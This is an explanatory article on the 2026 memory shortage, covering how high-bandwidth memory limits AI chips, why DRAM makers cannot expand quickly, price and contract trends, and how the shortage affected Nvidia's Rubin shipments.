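# The 2026 memory shortage and its effects on AI data centers and GPU plans

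## Why does an AI chip need so much high-bandwidth memory?

The 2026 memory shortage is a worldwide shortfall of DRAM, the working memory of computers. Its main cause is the construction of data centers for artificial intelligence. Most of the AI accelerators that do the computing in those data centers depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and expensive kind of DRAM. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make more than 90 percent of all DRAM, and SK Hynix is the leading producer of HBM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The analysis projects that data centers will consume roughly 70 percent of the world's memory output in 2026. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast that the HBM shortage,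 which began in 2025, will last at least until the end of 2027.

An AI chip's memory capacity, measured in gigabytes (GB), limits how large a model it can hold and how many people it can serve at once. Memory bandwidth, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s), limits how fast the chip can produce text. A shortage can affect either one, because memory makers may ship too little memory or memory that runs slower than the customer wanted.

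### The kinds of DRAM

All kinds of DRAM store bits in much the same cells, but they differ in how they are packaged and connected to the processor. Ordinary servers use DDR5, which comes on modules that plug into sockets near the main processor, or CPU. LPDDR5X is a low-power kind used in phones. Nvidia, which designs most AI accelerators, also puts it beside the CPU in its newest systems, on a removable module called SOCAMM. GDDR7 chips sit on the circuit board around a gaming GPU. HBM sits inside the accelerator's package, next to the processor.

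Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give ballpark figures for three of these kinds.

| | Capacity | Bandwidth | Power | Bandwidth per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W | 41 GB/s |
| One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 W | 4 GB/s |
| One LPDDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 3 W | 17 GB/s |

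It would take 32 of those DDR5 modules to match the bandwidth of one HBM stack, and they would draw almost ten times the power. But HBM is a poor choice for storing a lot of data cheaply. The DDR5 module holds five times as much data per watt, and HBM's price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DRAM was still getting cheaper. The prices of both surged in 2026.

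### Inside an HBM stack

A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) starts with a base die, which handles the traffic to and from the processor. The maker piles DRAM dies on top, 12 in most current products and 16 in the tallest, and connects them with through-silicon vias, vertical wires that run through the chips. The finished stack sits beside the processor on an interposer, a layer of very fine wiring that links the two. This joining step is called advanced packaging, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC calls its version CoWoS. HBM4, the generation in the newest accelerators, has about 2,000 data connections per stack, twice as many as HBM3E, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of Micron's talk at a chip-design conference.

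The connections between the memory stacks and the processor have to be short, so the stacks sit along the processor's edges, where space is limited. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes a layout with two stacks on each long edge of a processor die, or eight stacks for a package with two dies. Because the edge space is limited, a designer can't simply add a ninth stack to get more memory.

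A technician can't replace a faulty stack the way they can replace a server module. *Hot Chips '26* (Fireside Alpha, 2026) quotes Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni telling the conference that one bad DRAM die means a reliability problem for the entire package. Stacks are also hard to cool. *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (TrendForce, 2026) explains that the bottom layers run hottest while the cooling works from the top, so every extra layer lengthens the path the heat has to travel.

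### Two formulas

Most of the claims about AI chips and memory come down to two multiplications. For capacity:

Capacity = stacks × DRAM dies per stack × capacity per die

Memory makers measure a die in gigabits, and eight gigabits make a gigabyte. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, allows HBM4 dies of 24 or 32 gigabits, so 3 or 4 GB. Nvidia's current accelerator, Rubin, has eight stacks of 12 dies with 3 GB each:

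8 × 12 × 3 GB = 288 GB

For bandwidth, the HBM4 formula is:

Bandwidth = stacks × 2,048 connections × pin speed ÷ 8

Pin speed is the data rate of one connection, in gigabits per second (Gbps). As before, dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. JEDEC's standard sets the pin speed at 8 Gbps. Eight stacks at that speed would give Rubin 16,384 GB/s, or about 16.4 TB/s.

Nvidia wanted more bandwidth than the standard specifies, and its technical description of the Rubin architecture gives up to 22 TB/s, which requires about 10.7 Gbps per pin. The company's current specification lists 19.2 TB/s, or about 9.4 Gbps per pin, with the same capacity. Amir (2026) reported the reduction in bandwidth at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*.

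Nvidia's rival AMD reaches a similar speed with slower memory by using 50% more stacks per chip. AMD says its MI455X has 12 stacks, with 432 GB of capacity and 23.3 TB/s of bandwidth. By the same formula, each pin needs to run at only about 7.6 Gbps, which is below the JEDEC rate. In a shortage, Nvidia's design depends on the supply of the fastest parts the makers can produce, while AMD's depends on getting more parts.

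The chip families that matter for the shortage are these:

- Blackwell is Nvidia's generation before Rubin and uses HBM3E.
- Rubin is the 288 GB HBM4 generation that Nvidia is now shipping, usually in racks of 72 with its Vera CPUs.
- Rubin Ultra is the planned 2027 follow-on; Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes test designs with as little as 192 GB.
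- AMD's MI400 series includes the MI455X and competes with Rubin.
- AMD's MI500 series should follow in 2027 with HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4, according to ServeTheHome.

### Why writing text depends on bandwidth

A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed. It handles a request in two phases. During prefill the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decode it produces the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on the ones before it. The processor's own on-chip storage is far too small for the weights. At every decode step it therefore has to fetch them from HBM again, use each one briefly, and move on. That puts a ceiling on speed:

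Steps per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per step

Meta's openly available Llama-3-70B is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but its dimensions are public. It has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 GB. Each step reads all of them, so one Rubin chip at 19.2 TB/s can run at most 19,200 ÷ 140, or about 137, steps per second for a single user. At the earlier figure of 22 TB/s, the limit would have been 157. Doubling the processor's arithmetic speed without changing the memory would leave the limit at 137.

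In this example, the chip uses each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition, or about one operation per byte it reads. Nvidia rates Rubin at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly 208 operations for every byte the memory can deliver. Serving a single user therefore uses less than one percent of the chip's 16-bit computing capacity.

Real systems can fall well short of the ceiling set by bandwidth. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single-user decoding of models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia chips. In the main test, the L4, a slow and cheap chip, reached about 81 percent of its bandwidth limit, while the much faster H100 reached 27 percent. Part of the gap came from the time the CPU spends launching thousands of small tasks on the GPU, which faster memory does not shorten. When Chen had the H100 replay a recorded sequence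 of those tasks, it ran about 26 percent faster, while the L4 gained under 3 percent. Small models with one user are the worst case because each step is so short. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any claim that 10 percent less bandwidth means 10 percent less output. In its description of Rubin, Nvidia calls decode "fundamentally memory subsystem bound" and adds that the bandwidth software achieves matters more than the peak on the specification sheet.

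Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, which eases the demand for memory bandwidth but adds to the demand for capacity. The weights fall into groups, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so a step for a single user reads only the active weights. But the next token could need any of the experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model of this type, has 670 GB of weights, according to *BOOST* (2026), more than two Rubin chips can hold.

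### Why capacity limits the number of users

Operators reduce the time a chip's arithmetic units sit idle by serving many people at once. If 50 users share a step, the chip reads the weights once and produces 50 tokens. They can keep adding users until the memory is full.

What fills it is the KV cache, the stored record of each conversation. To write the next token, the model compares it with everything earlier in the text. The chip keeps the intermediate results for those earlier tokens (the "keys" and "values" of the name) so that it doesn't have to compute them afresh at each step. The size follows from the model's design:

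KV cache = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

For every token in a conversation, a model stores one key and one value in each KV head of each layer. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads per layer, a head dimension of 128 and two bytes per number, so each token takes up 327,680 bytes (2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2). *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that a single conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up 42 GB.

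Put the model back on a Rubin chip. The weights leave 148 GB free. That is room for about 110 conversations of 4,000 tokens, 13 of 32,000, or three of 128,000. (A working system also needs some memory for other things, so these are generous numbers.)

All users share the same weights, but each has a separate cache that the chip must read at every step. With 13 users at 32,000 tokens each, the chip reads about 280 GB per step, half weights and half caches. The maximum speed falls to 69 steps per second, but each step now yields 13 tokens, so the chip can produce about 890 tokens per second in total, seven times what it could produce for a single user with a conversation of the same length.

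If the capacity is cut to 192 GB and the bandwidth stays the same, only four such users fit, and total output drops to about 420 tokens per second. Cutting memory by a third has reduced output by more than half. The loss is usually smaller, because the weights in this example take up so much of one chip's memory. When the model is spread over a rack of 72 chips, the weights take up only a small part of the pooled memory. Less memory still reduces output, though, so a chip with unchanged computing speed and less memory can be a noticeably worse product.

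Conversations are also getting longer. At Hot Chips, Nvidia described inputs growing from 1,000–32,000 tokens to 100,000–400,000 as AI agents take on tasks with many steps, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). At 400,000 tokens, one user's cache on Llama-3-70B would reach 131 GB, nearly the size of the model. Newer designs need much less. *BOOST* puts DeepSeek R1's cache at about 1 GB per user at 32,000 tokens, while Llama-3-70B needs more than 10 GB. But the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

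Some of the data that doesn't fit in HBM can go in the LPDDR5X beside the CPU. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, each CPU has up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X, and software can treat it and the HBM as one pool. The LPDDR5X delivers 1.2 TB/s, while the HBM on the two GPUs that share it delivers over 38 TB/s. LPDDR5X therefore works well for storing a conversation's data while the user is away, but it is too slow to be a good source of data during text generation.

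### Training is different

Training, like prefill, processes long stretches of text in parallel. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to thousands of tokens, so its speed is usually limited by arithmetic rather than bandwidth. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that for the Chinese model Qwen3, decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. Nvidia acted on this difference in 2025 when it announced the Rubin CPX, a prefill chip that uses GDDR7 instead of HBM. Expensive HBM is wasted on prefill, as SemiAnalysis argued at the time.

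Training also needs HBM. The chips have to hold the weights, the corrections to the weights and many intermediate results at the same time, so capacity matters a lot. A growing part of training is also reinforcement learning, in which the model writes long answers and a grader scores them. Writing those answers is decode, which needs as much bandwidth here as it does in a chatbot.

### Computing speed is growing faster than bandwidth

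Micron argued in its Hot Chips talk that this imbalance is getting worse. According to its slides, the computing speed of accelerators grows about threefold every two years, while HBM bandwidth grows less than twofold, though Sreeramaneni said in the talk that bandwidth growth was "more like 2x". At those rates, computing speed would increase about 27-fold in six years and bandwidth at most 8-fold.

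Micron sells HBM, so it has an interest in saying that computing speed is growing faster than memory bandwidth. Evidence from other sources supports the claim but suggests that the gap is widening somewhat more slowly. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, found that the 64-bit computing speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold, or about 2.4 and 1.8 times every two years. Their comparison uses the same number format throughout, whereas some headline gains in AI computing speed come from switching to shorter numbers. Rubin fits the pattern, with 3.5 times Blackwell's computing speed for training in the same 4-bit format and about 2.4 times its bandwidth, at 19.2 TB/s.

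Chipmakers have responded by surrounding each processor with more and more memory. In the package that Micron showed, with two GPU dies and eight 12-high stacks of HBM4, the memory had more than eight times the silicon area of the GPUs, or about 90 percent of the total. Each Rubin GPU contains 96 DRAM dies, and a rack of 72 GPUs contains 6,912. Nvidia's reference design for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, with 3.8 million DRAM dies in their HBM alone. The site's CPUs can also take up to 30 million GB of LPDDR5X, about two and a half times the capacity of the HBM. Each gigabyte of HBM, however, uses about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of DDR5.

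## Why can memory makers not catch up quickly?

HBM and ordinary DRAM are made in the same factories, and a new factory takes years to build. Both start as silicon wafers, thin discs that a chip factory, or fab, processes in hundreds of steps and then cuts into dies. A maker can shift wafers between products fairly quickly, but it can't quickly process more wafers because it is short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that hold the machines.

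### Dividing a fixed number of wafers

The threefold difference in silicon use between HBM and ordinary DRAM grows with each generation, according to Micron's Manish Bhatia, whose remarks S&P Global (2026) summarizes. At a seminar in South Korea's parliament, the research firm TechInsights attributed the difference to HBM's larger dies and the need to stack and test them, as 박 (2026) reports in *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다"*. Small losses compound with each added layer, so if each layer of a 12-high stack bonds correctly 99 percent of the time, only 89 percent of the stacks work. Each failed stack also wastes good dies.

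Suppose the whole industry processes 100 wafers, 80 for ordinary DRAM and 20 for HBM, and call the bits on one wafer of DDR5 one unit. If HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit, the makers produce 80 units of ordinary DRAM and 6.7 of HBM. Moving 10 more wafers to HBM raises HBM output by 3.3 units (50 percent) and cuts ordinary DRAM output by 10 units (12.5 percent), so total output falls by 8 percent. If HBM took four times as many wafers per bit, the same move would add only 2.5 units of HBM.

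The market research firm TrendForce expects HBM bit growth of 50–60 percent in 2027 and says this will still fall short of demand (*DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027*, 2026). In the example, growth of 50 percent in HBM and 20 percent in everything else would take 126 wafers, so the makers would have to expand by 26 percent to deliver 22 percent more bits. That bit growth is close to what the industry expects to manage. SK Hynix forecasts bit growth in the mid-twenties of percent for the whole DRAM market in 2027, about the same as in 2026, according to a Chinese account of its October call with analysts (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, 2026).

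Memory makers are limited in how many more wafers they can take from ordinary DRAM because AI data centers need a lot of it too. SK Hynix's shipments of DDR5 for servers rose by more than 40 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its total DRAM shipments rose by about 10 percent. Phones and PCs are getting a smaller share of the supply instead, and SK Hynix expects manufacturers to ship fewer of both.

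The ratio will probably get worse. Samsung told analysts in October that the dies for HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, are larger than earlier ones and need more steps to make the metal wiring (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*).

### When new supply arrives

The quickest way to get more memory is to convert an existing fab to a finer manufacturing process, so that each wafer holds more bits. SK Hynix is converting lines to its newest process, called 1c, and raising output at a new fab. It expects to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third. But conversion adds less output than it used to, as Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said on a call in June, according to 杨 in *手握千亿美元保底长单！美光CEO*. Mehrotra also blamed HBM's use of wafers, the lack of cleanroom space, and shortages of labor and energy infrastructure that slow fab construction.

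Dan Kim of TechInsights says a new fab takes more than three years, and CSIS puts the cost at $15–20 billion. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) gives the dates below for SK Hynix's two Korean sites, and Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gives the date for Singapore.

| Site | Maker | What it adds | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| M15X, South Korea | SK Hynix | More HBM4 | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
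| Yongin, South Korea, first phase | SK Hynix | A new fab | Full-scale operation in 2027 |
| Singapore | Micron | HBM assembly and testing | Contributes from 2027 |
| Idaho | Micron | A new DRAM fab | First wafers around mid-2027 |
| Pyeongtaek, South Korea, fifth line | Samsung | A new fab | 2028, under a plan from November 2025 |
| Indiana | SK Hynix | HBM packaging, no new wafers | 2028, under a plan from 2024 |

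Finished HBM arrives long after a factory produces its first wafers. Engineers first have to adjust the machines until enough of the dies work. Each wafer then spends months in production, after which the maker tests the dies, stacks them and tests the stacks. Finally, the customer runs its own validation tests before it accepts the product in volume.

Even memory makers that already have fabs need months to get a new generation through customer testing and raise output. SK Hynix shipped samples of HBM4E in the second quarter of 2026, and customers were still testing it in late October. Samsung plans to start mass production in the first half of 2027 and raise output in the second half. Micron's Idaho fab, which should produce its first wafers around mid-2027, is therefore unlikely to add much HBM before 2028.

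Much of the new investment will take even longer. 鲍 (2026) reports in *美光电话会* that Micron plans capital spending of about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, which began in September 2026, and more in the second half. Most of the increase will go to buildings rather than machines. Samsung and SK Hynix also plan four fabs in southwestern South Korea for 800 trillion won, or about $600 billion. That is roughly $150 billion per fab, many times the CSIS figure, so the plan may well include equipment that the companies would buy over many years. The government aims to prepare the industrial site in under five years, so these fabs will come too late to ease the present shortage.

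Memory makers are also limiting supply by choice. IDC (2026), a market research firm, lists "deliberate supply discipline among major producers" as a cause of the shortage, alongside AI demand. SK Hynix says it will adjust the size and timing of its investments, which leaves it room to slow down if prices weaken.

In the October report *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, Han (2026) cites industry sources who expect DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50 percent for two to three quarters. This is hard to reconcile with SK Hynix's plan to ship 25 percent more. The sources may have been describing deliveries to smaller buyers, which can shrink while total output grows if the makers send more to their largest customers.

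### Prices and profits

Worldwide DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369 percent from a year earlier, according to estimates from the research firm Counterpoint reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Shipments rose by only about 4 percent, which implies that the average price per bit rose to about four and a half times its earlier level. Some of that increase reflects a shift toward more expensive products, but most of it comes from higher prices for the same products.

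The three makers' latest results show where the money went. The SK Hynix figures come from SK hynix (2026) and Evertiq, the Samsung figures from 권, and the Micron figures from 鲍.

| Maker | Latest quarter | Revenue | Margin | Long-term agreements | Supply already committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | July–September | 104.6 trillion won (about $78 billion) | 80% operating | 14 | Over half of 2027 and 2028 capacity |
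| Samsung, chip division | July–September | 147.1 trillion won (about $110 billion) | 72% operating | 10, with 10 more in talks | All HBM for 2027 |
| Micron | To September 3 | $54.2 billion | 87% gross | 26 | Over 75% of 2027 output |

Micron's gross margin is calculated before research and overhead costs are deducted, so it is not comparable with the other two figures. Samsung's figure covers a division that includes a contract chipmaking business, which analysts believe is losing money, so its margin on memory alone is probably higher than 72 percent.

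HBM4 is the memory whose price matters most to AI chipmakers. TrendForce expects it to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the 288 GB (2,304 gigabits) in one Rubin GPU would cost about $6,900 to $12,700.

Even at such prices, HBM may not be the best use of a wafer. A wafer yields about a third as many bits of HBM as of DDR5, so HBM has to sell for about three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) gives the average US price of a 32 GB DDR5 kit as about $675, or $2.64 per gigabit. Memory makers receive less than this retail price, but three times $2.64 is $7.92, well above TrendForce's range for HBM4.

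SK Hynix and Micron both told analysts that higher HBM prices in 2027 will narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM, which implies that ordinary DRAM is currently more profitable. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* describes SK Hynix as raising its margins by moving toward HBM at the expense of other DRAM, an account that fits the start of the shortage better than the end of 2026. Micron now keeps its share of the HBM market in line with its share of all DRAM, and Samsung has set itself the same target. To get more wafers, AI chipmakers have to outbid the buyers of server memory, who are often the same cloud companies that buy the AI chips.

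Prices are still rising, but more slowly. TrendForce forecast in mid-November that the average price of general-purpose DRAM would rise 10–15 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026. For 2027, it expected increases of 5–10 percent in the first quarter, 3–8 percent in the second and 0–5 percent in each of the last two. Compounded, these 2027 increases would make prices 8–31 percent higher at the end of the year than at the start.

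A week later TrendForce lowered its forecasts for 2027 memory revenue, as IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports. Some cloud companies had begun to cut their orders for server memory and storage in the fourth quarter. Other cloud companies quickly took the DRAM they gave up, so TrendForce still expects a tight DRAM market all year, though contract prices may be flat in the second half. It now forecasts 2027 DRAM revenue of $1.15 trillion, up 69 percent. No other buyers made up for the cuts in NAND flash, the memory used for storage, and TrendForce expects oversupply and falling prices there.

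An earlier TrendForce forecast suggests why some buyers were pulling back. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), from August, forecasts that the large cloud companies' capital spending will grow by 50 percent in 2027 and that the share going to DRAM and NAND will rise from 47 to 68 percent. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $53 goes to things other than memory. In 2027 they would spend $150, with only $48 left for everything else. They would be spending less on processors, buildings and power equipment during the largest construction boom in their history, which they seem unlikely to accept for long.

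### What the contracts promise

Memory makers traditionally sold much of their output at prices they renegotiated every few months. The new agreements typically run for five years. SK Hynix's contracts let the price move with the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits to back their purchase plans.

Micron has disclosed the most detail about its agreements with customers. They are take-or-pay, so a customer must pay even if it doesn't want the memory, and many set minimum and maximum prices. In June Micron had 16 agreements, which guaranteed at least $100 billion of revenue at the minimum price and volume. By the end of September it had 26, worth about $150 billion, and customers had backed them with $32 billion, nearly all of it in cash deposits. Some of the agreements run into 2031.

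Samsung wants contracts to cover 60–70 percent of its capacity in 2030. Its customers now include data-center operators and makers of phones, cars and network equipment, and some are asking for more capacity than it can add.

These agreements help bring about new supply because a maker can borrow and build against guaranteed orders. Micron's finance chief cited them as the reason the company was willing to start new fabs so early. They do not increase the memory supply in 2027, though, so what is reserved for companies that signed leaves less for those that did not.

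### How long will it last?

SK Hynix extended its forecast for the shortage by about three years in nine months, though the first forecast was about HBM and the later ones were about memory in general. In October 2025 it expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). In July 2026, on the day the company listed on Nasdaq, chief executive Kwak Noh-Jung said that 2027 would be the "worst year" and that the shortage would last until at least 2030, according to Roach's *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (2026). The company repeated the 2030 forecast in August and on October 28.

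The other two makers are less definite. Micron said in June that it expected supply to improve gradually in 2028 but could not say when it would catch up with demand. On September 30 Mehrotra said that supply would be much tighter in fiscal 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and that he did not yet see supply and demand returning to balance. Samsung said on October 29 that supply would remain tight in 2028, citing market research firms rather than its own orders.

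People who don't sell memory widely expect the shortage to continue in 2027, but they agree less about what follows. Kim of TechInsights said in September that it would last far longer than the few quarters some people in the United States expected. IDC wrote in June that the imbalance should persist beyond 2027 in key segments, but that the conditions behind high prices "won’t hold indefinitely".

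Others expect the shortage to begin easing in 2028. *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* (Hwang, 2026), a Counterpoint report from March, acknowledges that some analysts predict a shortage through 2030 but calls 2028 the likely "inflection point" because new production sites will be increasing output then. Pritchard writes that TrendForce expects contract prices to fall that year. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in October that memory may slow before other kinds of chips. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that investors were already worried about oversupply.

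The forecast that the shortage will last through 2027 is more reliable than the forecast that it will last until 2030. The fabs that could change the 2027 outcome either already exist or will open too late, and TrendForce kept its forecast for that year even while cutting its revenue figures. For the shortage to last until 2030, demand would have to exceed supply for three more years despite several new fabs. SK Hynix bases its case for 2030 partly on demand from self-driving cars and robots, which is much harder to predict than next year's server orders.

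### Could the shortage end in a glut?

Memory makers gain from talk of a long shortage, because a customer who expects scarcity until 2030 has more reason to sign a five-year contract at today's prices and pay a deposit. Their statements about demand should therefore be read with some caution. SK Hynix said in October that customers wanted "more than double that of what we can supply today". But this describes requests to one company, and a nervous buyer may ask all three makers for the same memory, so that one planned purchase appears in three order books.

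The deposits are better evidence that the shortage will last. Customers have put up $32 billion for Micron's agreements, about a fifth of the guaranteed revenue, and they probably wouldn't have done that if they expected memory to be plentiful in a year. But they may be protecting themselves against a longer shortage that they think is only possible.

Past memory booms ended in oversupply because high prices led all the makers to expand at once. The new output arrived together, sometimes just as demand weakened. In early 2023 the industry held 31 weeks of memory inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, warns that the danger of a glut this time may come only when the new plants start up.

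Shareholders appear to take the risk seriously. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix's shares rose almost 11 percent on the day it announced its record profit, but were still just over 50 percent below their mid-year peak. The day before, the Bank of Korea had estimated that South Korea's exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if large American technology companies curb their infrastructure spending.

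SK Hynix argues that this boom is different for two reasons. The contracts let it see demand several years ahead, and more investment and fabs do not automatically increase supply, since HBM uses so much capacity and finer processes add fewer bits than they once did. TechInsights partly agrees. In a mid-2026 issue of its newsletter, it calls the memory market "still fundamentally cyclical" but less so than before, because most HBM is not a commodity that customers can buy from anyone.

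The contracts do offer protection, and Micron says even its floor prices would give it better margins than the best quarter of any earlier boom. But they cover only part of what makers can produce. SK Hynix has contracts for a little over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and would sell the rest at market prices. A maker might also be reluctant to enforce a floor price against a cloud company it hopes to supply for another decade.

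The argument about fabs is weaker, because makers can also move wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM. In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 wafers make HBM. If AI companies cut their orders and the makers moved 10 wafers back, the market would lose 3.3 units of HBM and gain 10 of ordinary DRAM. HBM holds supply down only while customers keep buying it. A fall in HBM demand would increase the total number of bits on sale when buyers wanted fewer of them.

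A glut would therefore probably appear first in ordinary DRAM. China's CXMT is also adding ordinary DRAM capacity, and TechInsights expects its expansion to go mainly there rather than into HBM for now. CXMT has about 30 percent of the Chinese DRAM market and almost none of the North American one. Server memory could then get cheaper for AI companies while the fastest HBM, which still has to pass customers' tests, remained hard to get.

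## How has the shortage affected Nvidia's Rubin?

Nvidia began shipping Rubin in the second half of 2026, as promised. But the chip's HBM4 memory is 13 percent slower than the company announced in January, and Nvidia has probably shipped fewer chips than analysts first expected. Early in the year, the memory's speed seems to have been a bigger problem than its supply.

### From "full production" to the first racks

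In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected Rubin to enter mass production in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. In January 2026, at the CES trade show, Nvidia announced that Rubin was already in "full production", but finished systems were still planned for the second half of the year, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* noted. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* reported that in January the chips had come back from the factory and engineers were starting up the first systems in Nvidia's own labs.

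In July, Nvidia said that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, was the first AI cloud provider to start up and validate a Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. The same month, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin systems (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Volume shipments began in August, according to *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026).

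Nvidia forecast $20 billion of Rubin sales for the quarter ending in October (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*). *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that it met that forecast. Rubin made up a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue that quarter. By November, Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius.

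Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said in the company's November 17 results that Rubin was off to an "explosive start". Nvidia says it is the fastest product ramp in its history. Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that the company gave no shipment count or average price. If each system costs more than the last one did, Rubin could set a record in dollars without a record number of chips. Peterson, writing for a company that rents out GPUs, describes Rubin in mid-November as available at several clouds "although scarce".

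### How many chips are missing?

In *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026), published on April 8, TrendForce lowered its forecast for Rubin's share of Nvidia's 2026 high-end GPU shipments from 29 to 22 percent. Also in the first half of the year, John Vinh, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, estimated that Nvidia would make 1.5 million Rubin GPUs in 2026 instead of the planned 2 million, according to the financial news site Parameter.

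KeyBanc and TrendForce cut their Rubin forecasts by about the same proportion. TrendForce also lowered its forecast for growth in Nvidia's total high-end GPU shipments, from 26.8 percent to about 26 percent. If Nvidia shipped 100 such GPUs in 2025, the old forecast implied 36.8 Rubins in 2026 (29 percent of 126.8) and the new one implies 27.7 (22 percent of 126). That is a reduction of about 25 percent, which matches KeyBanc's figure. The agreement is some evidence that the estimates were sound, but analysts who follow Nvidia often talk to the same suppliers, so the two estimates may not be fully independent.

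TrendForce expected Blackwell, the previous generation, to fill the gap. Blackwell's expected share rose from 61 to 71 percent, so the total barely changed. Nvidia would lose few sales, but its customers would get slower chips. The April mix would deliver about 10 percent less computing speed than the earlier one, counting each Rubin as 3.5 Blackwells (the ratio of their rated training speeds) and ignoring the few older chips.

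Nvidia's November results suggest that even the lowered estimates were too high. The research firm Bernstein forecasts that the price of a Rubin rack will reach $9.1 million, according to Wccftech. At that price, Rubin's $20 billion in quarterly sales would equal about 2,200 racks, or 158,000 GPUs. If Nvidia received only half as much per rack, the number would be 316,000. Nvidia expects total revenue of $130 billion for the quarter from November to January. If half of that came from Rubin, its sales would more than triple in three months, and the two quarters together would account for between about 670,000 and 1.35 million GPUs, still short of 1.5 million.

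This check is rough, especially for Vinh's estimate, which counts the chips Nvidia would make. A GPU made in December may not reach a customer until 2027. The comparison is fairer for TrendForce's figure, which counts shipments. Rubin brought in less than a fifth of data-center revenue in its first quarter on sale and almost nothing in the months before, so it would have to dominate shipments for the rest of the year to reach TrendForce's 22 percent.

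Nvidia was right about Rubin's date, but it shipped fewer Rubins than planned, as the analysts had predicted. Neither result is strong evidence of what caused the shortfall.

### Was memory to blame?

KeyBanc attributed the whole shortfall to HBM, saying SK Hynix and Micron could not deliver enough. Nvidia had not answered Parameter's questions by the time the article appeared. TrendForce attributed the delay to the time needed to validate HBM4, the move from CX8 to the newer CX9 network hardware, much higher power consumption, and the difficulty of getting good performance from more advanced liquid cooling. It did not estimate how much each contributed.

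Part of Rubin's delay was also Nvidia's choice, since strong Blackwell sales gave it less reason to hurry the next chip. In January, TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26 By Spec Upgrades* (2026) reported that demand for Blackwell had led Nvidia to raise its shipment targets for the B300, the top Blackwell chip, order more HBM3E for it, and revise Rubin's production schedule. According to TrendForce, this gave the memory makers more time to improve their HBM4.

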